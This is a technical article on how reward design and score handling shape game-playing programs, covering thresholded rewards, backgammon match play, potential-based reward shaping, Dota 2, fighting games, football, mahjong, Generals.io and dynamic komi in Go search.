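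The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show how often a strong program would face such a choice, and Morandin and colleagues did not train a program on raw scores to find out. Better evidence that raw scores weaken play comes from the experience of the programmers who switched to counting wins and from Gelly and Silver's report that the win-or-loss signal had been more successful. How much raw scores weaken play probably depends on the program, since the harm comes from positions where the move with the best average margin is not the move with the best chance of winning.

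### Games with a clock

How much risk a player should take depends on the score and how much of the game is left. In Go, a program can work out both from the board and the komi. A soccer program needs the score and the time remaining as separate inputs, because the positions of the players and the ball aren't enough to determine whether it should attack or defend.

McMillen and Veloso (2007), in *Thresholded Rewards*, worked out how to play such games optimally. They started from a Markov decision process, a standard model with a set of situations, a set of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one situation to another. Each goal scored adds 1 to a running score difference, and each goal conceded subtracts 1. At the end of the game, a threshold function converts the difference into the true reward, which is +1 if the team is ahead, 0 if it is tied, and −1 if it is behind.

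Their method adds the missing information to the state, which becomes a triple of the current situation, the number of time steps left and the score difference so far. It then solves the enlarged problem in four steps:

1. Start from the opening situation, with all h time steps left and the score level.
2. Add every state that can follow, with one time step fewer and an updated score, until no time is left.
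3. Give each final state its true reward, and every earlier state none.
4. Work back from the end. For each state, calculate the average value of what follows each action, and keep the action with the highest average.

Because time only runs forward, the program has to calculate each state only once. However, the problem is larger because there are more time steps and more possible scores at each step. In games where the score changes by at most one goal per step, the running time grows in proportion to A × S² × h², where A is the number of actions, S is the number of original situations and h is the number of time steps. Doubling the length of the game therefore roughly quadruples the running time.

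McMillen and Veloso's results come from a very simplified model of robot soccer, not from matches between real robots. The model has only three states: the team has just scored, has just conceded, or has done neither. At each step the team chooses one of three strategies, while the opponent's strategy stays fixed.

| Strategy | Team scores | Opponent scores | Average goal difference per step |
|---|---|---|---|
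| Balanced | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Offensive | 25% | 50% | −0.25 |
| Defensive | 1% | 2% | −0.01 |

A team that maximizes its goal difference always plays balanced. The offensive strategy looks terrible, since it gives up a quarter of a goal per step. With one step left, however, the expected true rewards are these:

| Score | Balanced | Offensive | Defensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| One goal ahead | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
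| Level | 0 | −0.25 | −0.01 |
| One goal behind | −0.95 | −0.75 | −0.99 |

The leader should defend and the trailing team should attack, although both choices have a negative average goal difference. Two steps from the end of a level game, the team should play balanced and then choose its strategy according to the score. Its expected reward is 0.05 × 0.98 − 0.05 × 0.75, or about +0.01. The two teams are equally likely to score on that step, but scoring helps the team slightly more than conceding hurts it, because it can adapt its strategy afterwards.

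These small gains add up over a longer game. With 120 steps, a team that always plays balanced wins 44.2% of games, loses 44.2% and draws the rest. The optimal policy wins about 50%, loses 35% and draws 15%, for an expected reward of 0.1457. It switches to defence with a large lead or to attack with a large deficit, and the goal difference needed for a switch shrinks as time runs out. Once the lead is larger than the number of steps left, every strategy has the same value, so the program defaults to balanced play, and Go programs play slack moves for the same reason.

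McMillen and Veloso also generated 5,000 random versions of the model in which the opponent was more likely to score than the team, whatever the team did. Maximizing the goal difference gave an average reward of −0.066, while maximizing the true reward gave +0.197. They describe this as winning with high probability against a superior opponent, which is generous. The team's chance of scoring was never more than 10% below the opponent's in relative terms, and an average of 0.197 means only that wins exceeded losses by about 20 percentage points. The opponent also couldn't change its strategy in response to the score. If both teams had the same strategies and used them equally well, neither could expect to win more often than it lost.

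Most of the benefit of using the score comes near the end of the game. On 60 of the random versions, the exact method averaged 0.170 and needed 43,200 states. A shortcut that used the score only in the last 80 of the 120 steps averaged 0.161 with 19,200 states. Another shortcut, which allowed a change of strategy only every 15 steps, needed 2,544 states but averaged 0.096.

### The match score in backgammon

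Backgammon players constantly have to adjust how much risk they take. Two players roll dice to move their 15 checkers each around the board and then off it, and the first player to reach a fixed number of points usually wins the match. An ordinary win earns one point. A gammon, a win before the loser has taken any checkers off the board, earns two.

Suppose a player must choose between a safe move and a bold one. The safe move wins 60 games in 100, none by a gammon. The bold move wins 55 games in 100, 25 of them by a gammon. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that the player never loses a gammon, nobody doubles the stakes, and each player has an even chance in any later game.

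| What counts | Safe move | Bold move | Better move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average points, with every point worth the same | +0.20 | +0.35 | Bold |
| Chance of winning the match: both players need 1 point | 60% | 55% | Safe |
| Chance of winning the match: player needs 1, opponent needs 2 | 80% | 77.5% | Safe |
| Chance of winning the match: player needs 2, opponent needs 1 | 30% | 40% | Bold |

In the last row, an ordinary win only ties the match, so it gives the player a 50% chance of winning the match. The safe move gives 0.60 × 0.5 = 30%, and the bold move gives 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.25 = 40%. The right move changes with the score across the last three rows, even though the checkers, the dice and the player's aim of winning the match stay the same. A program trained to maximize points per game would make the bold move every time.

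The doubling cube adds another decision that depends on the match score. Before rolling, a player may offer to double the stakes, and the opponent must either accept or concede the game at the current stake. A player who needs only one point gains nothing by doubling and would give up more points in a loss. If the opponent needs two points, losing the game loses the match at any stake, but doubling makes an ordinary win enough to win the match. The opponent should therefore normally double at the first opportunity. Many tournaments delay this double by suspending the cube for one game when a player first comes within a point of winning the match.

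## When intermediate rewards change the goal

A backgammon program trained on points per game makes the wrong moves in a match because its designer chose the wrong final reward. A designer can also accidentally change a program's goal by adding rewards during the game to help it learn.

Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards, for example for taking territory or damaging an opponent, because long games give very little feedback. In the team video game Dota 2, a program chooses about 20,000 actions per game (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). If the only reward comes at the end, the program can't easily learn which of those actions helped.

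A program can learn to collect the intermediate rewards instead of winning. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, retells a well-known case in which a program learning to ride a bicycle to a goal rode in circles instead. This happens when a program is rewarded for progress but not penalized for undoing it.

### Rewards that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this problem. The designer gives every state s of the game a score Φ(s), called its potential. (This Φ has nothing to do with the bell curve.) Whenever the program moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

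F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1. Values below 1 make later rewards count for less. When γ = 1, the program gains the rise in potential as a reward when it makes progress and loses the same amount when it gives up that progress, so riding in a circle adds nothing to its total reward.

Ng and his co-authors proved that adding F leaves the best policy (the rule for choosing an action in each state) unchanged. A limited converse also holds. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the theorem states that F's form is the only form of reward for moving between states that is safe without further assumptions about the environment.

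Shaping of this kind can still change how a program learns. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, adding F has the same effect as using the potentials as the program's initial estimates of how good each state is. Good estimates speed up learning and bad ones slow it down, but with enough experience the program should reach the same policy either way.

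The theorem therefore does not provide a way to eliminate slack moves. If every move in a Go position wins, every move is still equally good after the designer adds F. An initial estimate that favours large leads might leave the program playing fewer slack moves if training stops early, but the goal does not reward avoiding them.

### The potential of the final position

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains the cancellation simply: each step takes back the potential that the previous step added. The last step of a game has no successor, so nothing takes back the potential it added. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what remains after a game of N steps:

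shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(final state) − Φ(starting state)

The return is the discounted sum of all rewards. The term for the starting position is the same whatever the program does, so it can't affect the best policy. The term for the final position depends on how the game ends, so the program can increase its return by steering towards endings with a high potential.

Grześ gives an example with two endings, reached from a state with a potential of 0. One ending has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has no reward and a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the program receives 100 + 10γ for the first and 1,000γ for the second, so it picks the ending with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

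The remedy is to set the potential of every final state to zero, so that the last step subtracts the potential the program has built up. Grześ had earlier suggested paying no shaping reward on the last step, but the 2017 paper points out that this fails because the same difference in potential can appear one step before the end. Without discounting, any value works if it is the same for every final state. The condition also applies to games that stop at a time limit, where an ordinary mid-game position becomes the final state.

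Setting the final potential to zero can make learning slower. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) considers tasks that give a reward only for reaching a goal. With zero final potentials, every attempt that misses the goal gets the same total reward, however close it came. The paper's method keeps the final potentials so that it learns faster, but gives up the guarantee. In a game where only winning matters, though, a narrow loss and a heavy one should get the same total reward.

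With two or more players, each player's best policy depends on what the others do, so the guarantee has to cover Nash equilibria. These are sets of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. In *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014) proved that potential-based shaping leaves the equilibria unchanged for any number of players, even if each has a different potential. They also proved that any other form of shaping can change the equilibria in some games.

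Their proof assumes that final states have zero potential, and Grześ shows why this assumption is necessary. In a two-step game, two cooperating players can reach outcomes worth +10, +9 or −10. No equilibrium of the original game leads to −10. If the designer gives that final state a large enough potential and doesn't reset it to zero, a new equilibrium leads both players there.

### Rewarding every change in score

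In a game with points, the obvious intermediate reward is the change in the margin. A program that goes from 3 points ahead to 5 ahead receives a reward of 2. This is the reward F with γ = 1 and the current margin as the potential, so a designer could easily assume the theorem makes it safe.

Write m₀ for the margin at the start, m₁ for the margin after the first step and so on. The rewards for a whole game add up to

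(m₁ − m₀) + (m₂ − m₁) + … + (mₙ − mₙ₋₁) = mₙ − m₀

Every margin in the middle cancels, leaving the final margin minus the starting one. Since the starting margin is fixed, a program that receives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and w for each point of change is maximizing

(+1 or −1) + w × final margin

The designer meant to help the program learn to win and has added the margin to its goal. Setting the final potential to zero prevents this, as a three-step game shows:

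| Step | Margin before | Margin after | Reward for the change | Reward with final potential set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| 2 | +3 | −2 | −5 | −5 |
| 3 (game ends) | −2 | +8 | +10 | +2 |
| Total | | | +8 | 0 |

The two columns of rewards differ only in the last step. With the reset, the program treats the final margin as 0, so the last reward is 0 − (−2) = +2 and the total is 0. If the game had ended at +30 instead of +8, the reset total would still be 0, while the other column would total +30. With no reward on the last step, the total would be −2, the margin just before the end.

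A designer who does want the program to care about the margin can simply pay for it at the end. Without discounting, this gives the same total as paying for every change, though the program has to wait longer for the reward. (With discounting, points gained early in the game count for more than points gained late.)

### How small a weight changes the choice

How much the added margin matters depends on w. Suppose a program must choose between two options:

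| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Win | By 5 (90%) | By 40 (75%) |
| Loss | By 5 (10%) | By 10 (25%) |
| Average win/loss reward | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Average margin | +4.0 | +27.5 |
| Total with w = 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.775 |
| Total with w = 0.02 | 0.88 | 1.05 |

Option B has the higher total when 0.50 + 27.5w is more than 0.80 + 4w, which means w is more than 0.3/23.5, or about 0.013 per point.

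Even a weight of 0.013 per point makes the program take the kind of gamble that a program maximizing the margin alone takes when ahead. At that weight, it takes more than 150 points of margin to match the difference between winning and losing. Any win also scores higher than any loss at every positive weight, because a win adds a positive margin and a loss a negative one. But the program chooses the option with the highest average score, and the added margin reverses the order of those averages.

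In this scheme, the reward for a win is 2 higher than for a loss, so one percentage point of win probability is worth 0.02. The program will give up that percentage point to raise its average margin by more than 0.02/w points, which is about 1.5 points when w is 0.013 and 20 points when w is 0.001. A smaller weight makes bad gambles rarer but doesn't rule them out. If every move wins, the move with the largest margin has the highest reward, even when the weight is tiny.

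### Dota 2

OpenAI Five, the program Berner and colleagues describe, controlled all five characters on a Dota 2 team. The game has no final score, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other team's base. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, Team OG, two games to none.

The developers wanted to maximize the program's chance of beating professional players, but they trained it on a reward that also counted events such as collecting resources and characters dying. Winning the game earned 5 points. They subtracted the opposing team's rewards, so one side's gain was always the other's loss. They chose what to reward at the start of the project, based on their knowledge of the game, and made only minor changes later.

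Berner and colleagues write that these additional signals were important for successful training, but acknowledge that the guarantees of potential-based shaping "do not apply here". OpenAI Five's training goal therefore combined winning with other things. In principle, such a program could earn more reward by collecting more resources before finishing a won game.

The match results can't show whether it did. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 public games, which suggests that the mixture was a close enough proxy for winning in practice. But the human players abandoned 3,140 of the 7,215 games it won, so the program didn't have to finish the game in more than 40% of its wins.

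### Fighting games

In a one-on-one fighting game, each player starts with a stock of health and tries to knock the other out, so the natural margin is the difference in remaining health. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the reward used in FightLadder, a collection of five fighting games for training AI players. Leaving out an overall scaling factor, each step pays

λ × (health the opponent lost) − (health the player lost) + end bonus

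The number λ sets how aggressive the player is. A winner's end bonus increases with its own remaining health, and a loser's decreases with its opponent's remaining health.

With λ = 1, the step rewards add up to the final difference in health, apart from a constant, just as the changes in a Go score add up to the margin. But the default for Street Fighter II, Fatal Fury 2 and Mortal Kombat is λ = 3, chosen because it worked well in practice. Both players then gain reward by trading equal blows. Suppose a player leads by 50 health to 20 near the end of a timed round. An exchange in which the leader loses 20 and the opponent loses 10 gives the leader a reward of 3 × 10 − 20 = +10, which is more step reward than it would get by keeping away and letting the clock run out. With λ = 1, the same exchange would give the leader −10. These figures leave out the end bonus, which gives the leader some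 reason to protect its health.

Designers sometimes change the reward to get a different style of play. In *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Oh, Rho and colleagues used reward shaping to make three kinds of agent for the game Blade & Soul, including an aggressive and a defensive one, and trained them against each other. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) reports that the agents won 62% of their games against professionals at the game's 2018 world championship. Like OpenAI Five's record, that win rate doesn't show how the agents played when ahead.

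Passive play is a problem in fighting games too. *Diversity-based Deep Reinforcement Learning Towards Multidimensional Difficulty for Fighting Game AI* (2022) describes aggressive, balanced and counter-attacking agents trained with different rewards. All of them received a fixed penalty as the game went on, to keep them from stalling or repeating the same actions.

### Football

Google Research Football is a simulated football game for training AI players. Its basic reward, called SCORING, is +1 for scoring a goal and −1 for conceding one. These rewards add up to the goal difference, so a program that maximizes SCORING maximizes its margin. SCORING includes no separate reward for winning.

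Agents rarely score early in training, so *Google Research Football* (2019) also defines a shaped reward called CHECKPOINT. It divides the opponent's half into ten regions by distance from the goal. The first time a team has the ball in each region, it earns an extra 0.1, up to a total of 1 per game. When the team scores, it also receives any checkpoint rewards it hasn't yet collected.

Because a team keeps its checkpoint rewards once it has earned them, this is not potential-based shaping. A team that carries the ball all the way up the field and then loses 1–0 has a total of 0, the same as a team that draws 0–0 without ever entering the opponent's half. The distortion disappears after a team's first goal, because by then it has collected every checkpoint reward. A team in the lead has almost always scored, so the checkpoints hardly affect its play when ahead, though the underlying reward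 for goal difference still does.

Later projects combined several rewards. *Diversity is Strength* (2023) gives a reward of 1 for scoring a goal and 2 for winning, and −1 for conceding and −2 for losing. The difference between a win and a loss is therefore 4, so if there are no draws, one extra goal is worth as much as 25 percentage points of win probability. Under these two rewards, a team that is ahead would increase its expected reward if it raised its average goal difference by one, even if its chance of winning fell from 95% to 75%.

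In the same project, agents received a reward of 0.2 for gaining possession of the ball and a penalty of 0.2 for losing it, so the two nearly cancelled however often possession changed. One agent also received 0.0003 for holding the ball, to give it a more cautious style. No penalty offset this reward, so if the agent received it at every step, 3,000 steps with the ball would earn 0.9, almost as much as a goal.

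*Boosting Studies of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning on Google Research Football Environment* (2023) first uses different shaped rewards to produce a variety of playing styles. One of these is the goal difference at the end of the game, which the paper describes as encouraging offence. The final phase of training drops the shaped rewards and uses SCORING alone to "only focus on winning the game". But SCORING also rewards the margin of victory, valuing a 4–0 win four times as much as a 1–0 win.

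### Mahjong

In mahjong, four players compete over several rounds, and the goal is to do well in the game as a whole. A strong player sometimes loses a round on purpose to secure the game, so rewarding a program for its points in each round would train it toward the wrong goal.

Suphx, a mahjong program from Microsoft Research Asia, deals with this by using a prediction of the whole-game result as the reward for each round. According to *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021), its developers trained a network on records of top human players to predict the final reward from the rounds played so far.

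One natural way to turn such predictions into rewards is to use the change in the prediction from one round to the next. Suppose first place is worth +1, and before the last round the network predicts +0.6 for the leader. A player far behind wins a low-scoring hand at the leader's expense, but the leader still finishes first. The leader lost points in the round, but the reward is +0.4 because the actual result of +1 is higher than the predicted +0.6. Over the whole game, these rewards add up to the actual result minus the first prediction, so they don't change the goal, unlike rewards based on changes in points.

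*Suphx* (Li, Koyamada and colleagues, 2020) reports that its program ranked above 99.99% of the officially ranked human players on Tenhou, an online mahjong platform. The program combined prediction of the whole-game result with other new techniques, so the ranking doesn't measure how much the reward alone contributed.

### Generals.io

The online strategy game Generals.io is the best test of whether shaping changes how a program plays or only how fast it learns. Two players expand across a grid they can only partly see, and win by capturing the other's base, called the general. Captured land and castles produce more troops, so a small lead tends to grow.

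Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, trained an agent first on human games and then against earlier versions of itself. It received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, plus shaping rewards based on the potential

Φ = 0.3 × land + 0.3 × army + 0.4 × castles

Each term is the logarithm of the ratio of the agent's total to the opponent's, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The potential therefore measures the agent's material lead.

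Without shaping, the agent soon settled into gathering troops and attacking, which experienced defenders could fend off. With shaping, it built up a material advantage and avoided unnecessary risks. The shaped agent won 71.9% of 2,000 games against the unshaped one. Straka and Schmid also write that their final agent, when slightly ahead, made favourable trades and well-timed attacks to extend its lead.

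That is the opposite of slack play, and shaping may have produced it by giving the agent a new goal. Straka and Schmid cite the theorem but don't mention its condition on final states. If they didn't reset the potential, the agent's goal included its material lead at the end of the game. With no discounting, a win could then be worth anything from 0 to +2. But faster learning could also explain the difference, because the agent trained for only 36 hours on one graphics processor.

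A follow-up study, *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026), separates the two explanations better. It compared four training runs with shaping to four that used only wins and losses. The researchers set γ to 1 and the final potential to zero, so shaping could not change the goal. The potential counted land and army but not castles, and stopped rising once the agent had 30% more land and 60% more troops than its opponent.

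The shaped runs were slightly behind for about the first 1,500 rounds of training. By 5,000 rounds, after a day, they led by an average of 149 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 70% of games. By 10,000 rounds, the average lead had fallen to 93 points. Two of the four pairs of runs were then level, while the shaped run still led by 152 and 219 points in the other two. This is roughly what the theorem predicts if shaping only speeds up learning, but there were only four pairs, and the lead had not disappeared when the experiment ended.

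For their final agent, Straka and colleagues used no shaping and trained it on about ten times as many game turns as in the comparison. Instead, they started it on easier games, because an untrained agent playing at random almost never captures a distant general. The two generals started 2 to 6 squares apart, and the distance increased as the agent improved.

The resulting agent was much stronger. It beat one of the two top-rated human players 189–67 and the other 32–18, and won 22 of 23 games against the earlier shaped agent, losing the other to a connection failure. The two agents also differ in their networks and training methods, so the score between them isn't a fair test of shaping. It does suggest that the earlier unshaped agent attacked recklessly because its training was limited, and that more training can correct this without any reward for material.

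Straka and colleagues also found that many training positions came from games that were already decided. The agent's choice there made almost no difference to the expected result, so there was little to learn about winning. They discarded the three quarters of positions with the weakest signal, which halved the time for each round of training. But a program would have to learn tidy play when ahead from positions like these.

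## Changing the score target during search

When a position is already decided, a search has little basis for choosing between moves. A programmer can make the position look undecided, without retraining anything, by counting a simulated game as a win only if the program wins by, say, 20 points. In Go, the natural way to do this is to change the komi inside the search, a technique Go programmers call dynamic komi.

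### How dynamic komi works

For a program that is ahead, the technique has four steps:

1. Estimate the lead, for example from the average score of recent playouts.
2. Choose a pretended komi close to that lead. Subtract it from the program's margin at the end of every simulated game, before recording a win or a loss.
3. Search as usual, and play the move that does best in the pretended game.
4. Adjust the pretended komi as the game goes on, and shrink it to zero before the end so that the real score decides the last moves.

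With a pretended komi of 25, a simulated win by 30.5 points becomes +5.5 and still counts as a win, but a win by 20.5 becomes −4.5 and counts as a loss. The real game keeps its usual komi, and the opponent doesn't need to know about the pretended one.

In the earlier bell-curve example, a program 25 points ahead needed about 14,500 playouts per move to detect a one-point mistake. With a pretended komi of 25, its win probability drops to 50%, as in a level game, and about 1,260 playouts are enough. A program that is behind can do the reverse and add points to its own score.

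*MCTS with Information Sharing* (Baudiš, 2011), a master's thesis on the Go program Pachi, reports that the idea of using a pretended komi came mostly from Go players who didn't write programs. Programmers were sceptical because it deliberately makes the search inaccurate. By 2011, however, the programs Many Faces of Go and Aya both used some form of it.

People also changed the komi by hand. *Igo Hatsuyōron 120 and Go-Playing Programs*, a web page about a famous Go problem, recommends this for programs from 2009 to 2011 because they played best in roughly balanced positions. Althöfer's 2012 note on the technique and the history of its name also discusses manual adjustment.

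Althöfer credited dynamic komi with enabling Monte Carlo programs to cope with handicap games. His page *handicap 29 prize* describes a 1998 game in which Martin Müller gave Many Faces of Go 29 stones and still won by 6 points. As a harder test, Althöfer offered 1,000 euros if another program could beat that version of Many Faces while giving it the same handicap.

### Three rules for setting the komi

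Baudiš tried three rules in Pachi. The simplest is a schedule for handicap games:

pretended komi = 7 × handicap stones × (1 − move number / 200)

With six handicap stones, Pachi starts with a pretended komi of 42 points, which falls to 21 at move 100 and to zero at move 200. Baudiš values an extra stone at about 14 points, so the initial komi offsets only about half of the head start. Varying the komi between 4 and 14 points per stone made very little difference. The schedule doesn't depend on the score, so the pretended komi would be the same even if Pachi lost 30 points in the opening.

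The second rule follows the score. After a batch of playouts, Pachi multiplies its average result by a rate between 0 and 1 and adds that to the pretended komi. If Black is winning by 30 points on average and the rate is close to 1, the pretended komi rises by about 30 and the next batch averages about zero. The rate is

1 / (1 + exp(20 × (f − 0.75)))

where f is the fraction of the board that stones occupy. (The thesis prints a plus sign before the 0.75, presumably by mistake, because that would keep the rate near zero all game.) The rate is 0.99 when the board is half full, 0.5 at three quarters and 0.05 at 90%. Since it multiplies changes to the komi, this rule freezes the pretence late in the game and never removes it.

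The third rule follows the win probability in the pretended game:

- Below 45%, lower the pretended komi by one point.
- Above 50%, raise it by one point.
- In between, leave it alone.

Near the end of a game, this rule could make the komi jump back and forth. If Pachi is certain to win by 12.5, its win probability is about 100% with a pretended komi of 12 and about 0% with 13. Baudiš therefore added a ratchet. Whenever the win probability falls below 45% under a positive pretended komi, Pachi records that komi as a ceiling and does not raise the komi that far again. He got the best results when the ceiling never expired.

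This rule doesn't need to remove the pretended komi at the end of the game. If Pachi is 12.5 points ahead and the pretended komi is 11, it plays to keep a 1.5-point win under that komi, and so defends most of its real lead. Pachi's win probability stays near 50% throughout, so the komi shows who is ahead and by how much instead.

Both adaptive rules were unstable in the opening, so Pachi used the schedule for the first 20 moves on a full-size board. Baudiš also limited the pretended bonus that Pachi could add to its score when behind. A bonus of more than 30 points didn't help, and Pachi dropped the bonus once the game was about 95% over so that it could resign lost games.

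### Baudiš's results and his conjecture

The rule that follows the win probability was the best of the three overall. These are the results of even games on the full-size board:

| Pachi's rule | Opponent | Minutes per game | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | GNU Go | 3.6 | 27.3% ± 3.2 |
| Score | GNU Go | 3.6 | 26.3% ± 2.0 |
| Win probability | GNU Go | 3.6 | 29.0% ± 2.6 |
| Score | Pachi without dynamic komi | 3.6 | 46.0% ± 2.0 |
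| Win probability | Pachi without dynamic komi | 3.6 | 54.2% ± 3.4 |
| Win probability | Pachi without dynamic komi | 10 | 55.6% ± 2.2 |
| Win probability | Pachi without dynamic komi | 20 | 59.4% ± 3.2 |
| Win probability | Pachi without dynamic komi | 30 | 58.3% ± 3.4 |

The gain against GNU Go is within the margin of error. The gain against Pachi itself is clearer, but testing a program against a near-copy of itself often exaggerates an improvement. The score rule made Pachi weaker.

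Baudiš gives the handicap results only as charts. Both the schedule and the win-probability rule raised Pachi's win rate considerably when it took stones from GNU Go, and so started ahead, but only the win-probability rule helped when Pachi gave stones. Even with dynamic komi, Pachi as Black did worse than GNU Go's own weakest setting did against the same opponent, although Baudiš warns that a match between two versions of GNU Go may be a misleading comparison.

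Pachi could adjust the komi once per move or several times during a single search, and adjusting it several times worked significantly better. Frequent adjustment lets the komi settle quickly, but the tree then averages results scored with different komi. Suppose move A has won 80% of its 900 playouts and move B has won 78% of its 100. The search then raises the komi, and from then on A wins 50% of its playouts and B wins 53%, which makes B the better move. It would take 1,800 more playouts for A's average to fall to 60%, but only about 260 for B's, so the old results keep A's average higher.

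Pachi played better anyway, so Baudiš conjectured that search trees are resilient to changes in the evaluation function mid-search. His tests support the narrower claim that Pachi gained more from adjusting quickly than it lost from mixed averages. Pachi also changed the komi by only one point at a time, so the mixing was much milder than in the example.

### A network with a win probability for every komi

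Pachi could change the komi freely because it counted the score of every simulated game, but AlphaGo's value network had learned to predict results only at a komi of 7.5. This limitation caused problems even in ordinary games. DeepZenGo lost to the Chinese professional Mi Yuting in a game where the difference between a komi of 6.5 and 7.5 mattered. As a makeshift correction, one of its programmers proposed using a komi of 5.5 in the simulated games, so that averaging their results with those of the 7.5-komi network would behave like a komi of 6.5.

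*Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (Wu, Wu et al., 2017) describes a network trained to give 41 win probabilities for each position, one for every komi from −12.5 to 27.5. If Black finishes a training game 3 points ahead on the board, the game counts as a win for Black at every komi below 3 and a loss at every komi above that. For one sample position, the network gave Black a 60% chance of winning at a komi of 2.5, 51% at 4.5, 42% at 6.5 and 34% at 7.5.

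The komi at which the win probability crosses 50% is an estimate of the lead before komi. In games between strong amateurs, this estimate was within 7 points of the final result about 45% of the time at the start and 92% of the time near the end.

Wu and colleagues built their dynamic komi method on this network in their Go program CGI. For each komi, CGI averages the network's win probability with the results of simulated games, then sets the komi for the next move:

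1. If the win probability at the real komi is between 45% and 55%, use the real komi.
2. Otherwise, find the nearest komi that brings the win probability into that range.
3. Multiply the difference between the two komis by a rate that falls as the game goes on, and add the result to the real komi.

Suppose the real komi is 7.5, and Black's win probability is 57% at a komi of 10.5 and 53% at 11.5. The nearest suitable komi is 11.5, which is 4 points more than the real one. At full strength, CGI would therefore search as if Black had to give White 4 extra points. The rate at move i is

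1 / (1 + exp(c(i/B − s)))

where B is 361, the number of points on the board, c is 8 and s is 0.45.

| Move | Rate | What remains of a 20-point adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 19.5 points |
| 100 | 0.80 | 16 points |
| 162 | 0.50 | 10 points |
| 250 | 0.13 | 2.5 points |

Wu and colleagues reduce the adjustment late in the game because win probabilities are more precise then. But a program with a large lead then returns to the flat part of the win-probability curve just as the endgame begins, when slack moves are most common.

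They tested several methods with CGI playing White and giving stones to an earlier version of itself, so CGI started behind. Each result comes from 250 games at one second per move:

| Method | 1 stone | 2 stones | 3 stones | 4 stones | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dynamic komi | 74.0% | 50.0% | 30.4% | 10.8% | 41.3% |
| Score rule, using simulated games | 76.0% | 58.0% | 38.0% | 22.0% | 48.5% |
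| Win-probability rule, one-point steps | 71.6% | 46.8% | 30.4% | 9.2% | 39.5% |
| New method | 80.0% | 57.2% | 41.6% | 18.4% | 49.3% |

The new method's average gain of 8 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, but at individual handicaps, only its gains at 3 and 4 stones are larger than chance would easily produce. The simpler score rule did slightly better at 2 and 4 stones and about as well overall. In even games, CGI beat the earlier version 80.8% of the time without dynamic komi and 83.2% with the new method, a difference well within the margin of error.

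Baudiš found the opposite ranking for the two older rules. Wu and colleagues think one-point steps were too slow for a value network, whose output changes much more sharply with the komi than the results of simulated games do. CGI also had only a second per move, so it may not have had time for many adjustments.

The network made a large difference to the new method. With an ordinary value network, only the simulated games could respond to the pretended komi, and the method averaged just 41.9% over the four handicaps. (The 67.6% win rate that the paper's abstract reports is a comparison between the new network and an ordinary one, and doesn't measure dynamic komi.)

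We can learn little from these results about play when ahead, because CGI started every handicap game behind. A pretended bonus makes a losing program play patiently and wait for mistakes. This suits a game against a weaker opponent, but a stronger one might never make those mistakes.

### How a pretended komi changes risk

A program that is ahead should normally give up a few points for safety, but if its search treats the game as level, it sees no lead to protect. Suppose a program is really 10 points ahead, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and has three possible moves. The ordinary move changes neither figure. The other two each give up 2 points, but the safe move halves the standard deviation and the risky move doubles it.

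| Move | Real win probability | With a pretended komi of 10 | With a pretended komi of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84% | 50% | 31% |
| Safe | 95% | 34% | 8% |
| Risky | 66% | 46% | 36% |

The program should play the safe move. If the pretended komi equals its lead, it plays the ordinary move instead and gives up 11 percentage points of real win probability. If it overestimates its lead by 5 points, the komi exceeds its real lead, and it plays the risky move and gives up 29 percentage points. The main danger of dynamic komi for a leader is that a pretended deficit makes the program overplay as if it were really losing.

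Baudiš's best setting kept Pachi's win probability between 45% and 50%, so Pachi usually played as if it were slightly behind. It still won more games than it did without dynamic komi. Pachi apparently gained more from seeing a clearer difference between good and bad moves than it lost by playing less cautiously when ahead. This may not be true of a program whose search already distinguishes good moves from bad ones in lopsided positions.

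The danger is greatest near the end of the game. Suppose a program is winning by 8.5 points with a few moves left, and a pretended komi of 10 is still in force. A quiet move keeps the win but counts as a loss by 1.5. A gamble that wins by 12.5 in 30% of cases, and otherwise loses by 3.5, has a 30% chance of winning under the pretended komi, so the program gambles and loses a won game 70% of the time. A rule that lowers the komi during the search might correct this in time, but a fixed komi would not. Removing the pretended komi early avoids the problem but brings back the slack moves.

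No setting is likely to suit every program and opponent. Baudiš's schedule helped Pachi when it received handicap stones but not when it gave them, and Wu and colleagues used constants for the fading rate that were very different from his.

### A direct test in the endgame

In the Japanese workshop paper *Finding Optimal Variations using Difference Games in MCTS*, Nakamura and Ishida (2015) directly tested whether programs had stopped playing slack moves, which match results don't show. They made two versions of each of 14 endgame problems. In the close version, Black wins only by finding the best move. In the lopsided version, the best move is the same, but Black is so far ahead that even a pass would win. Each program tried every position 100 times.

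| Program | Best move found, close versions | Best move found, lopsided versions |
|---|---|---|
| Pachi without dynamic komi | 100% | 48% |
| Pachi with dynamic komi | 98% | 62% |
| libEGO, another open-source program | 99% | 43% |
| libEGO with their method | 66% | 71% |

(These are averages over the 14 problems.)

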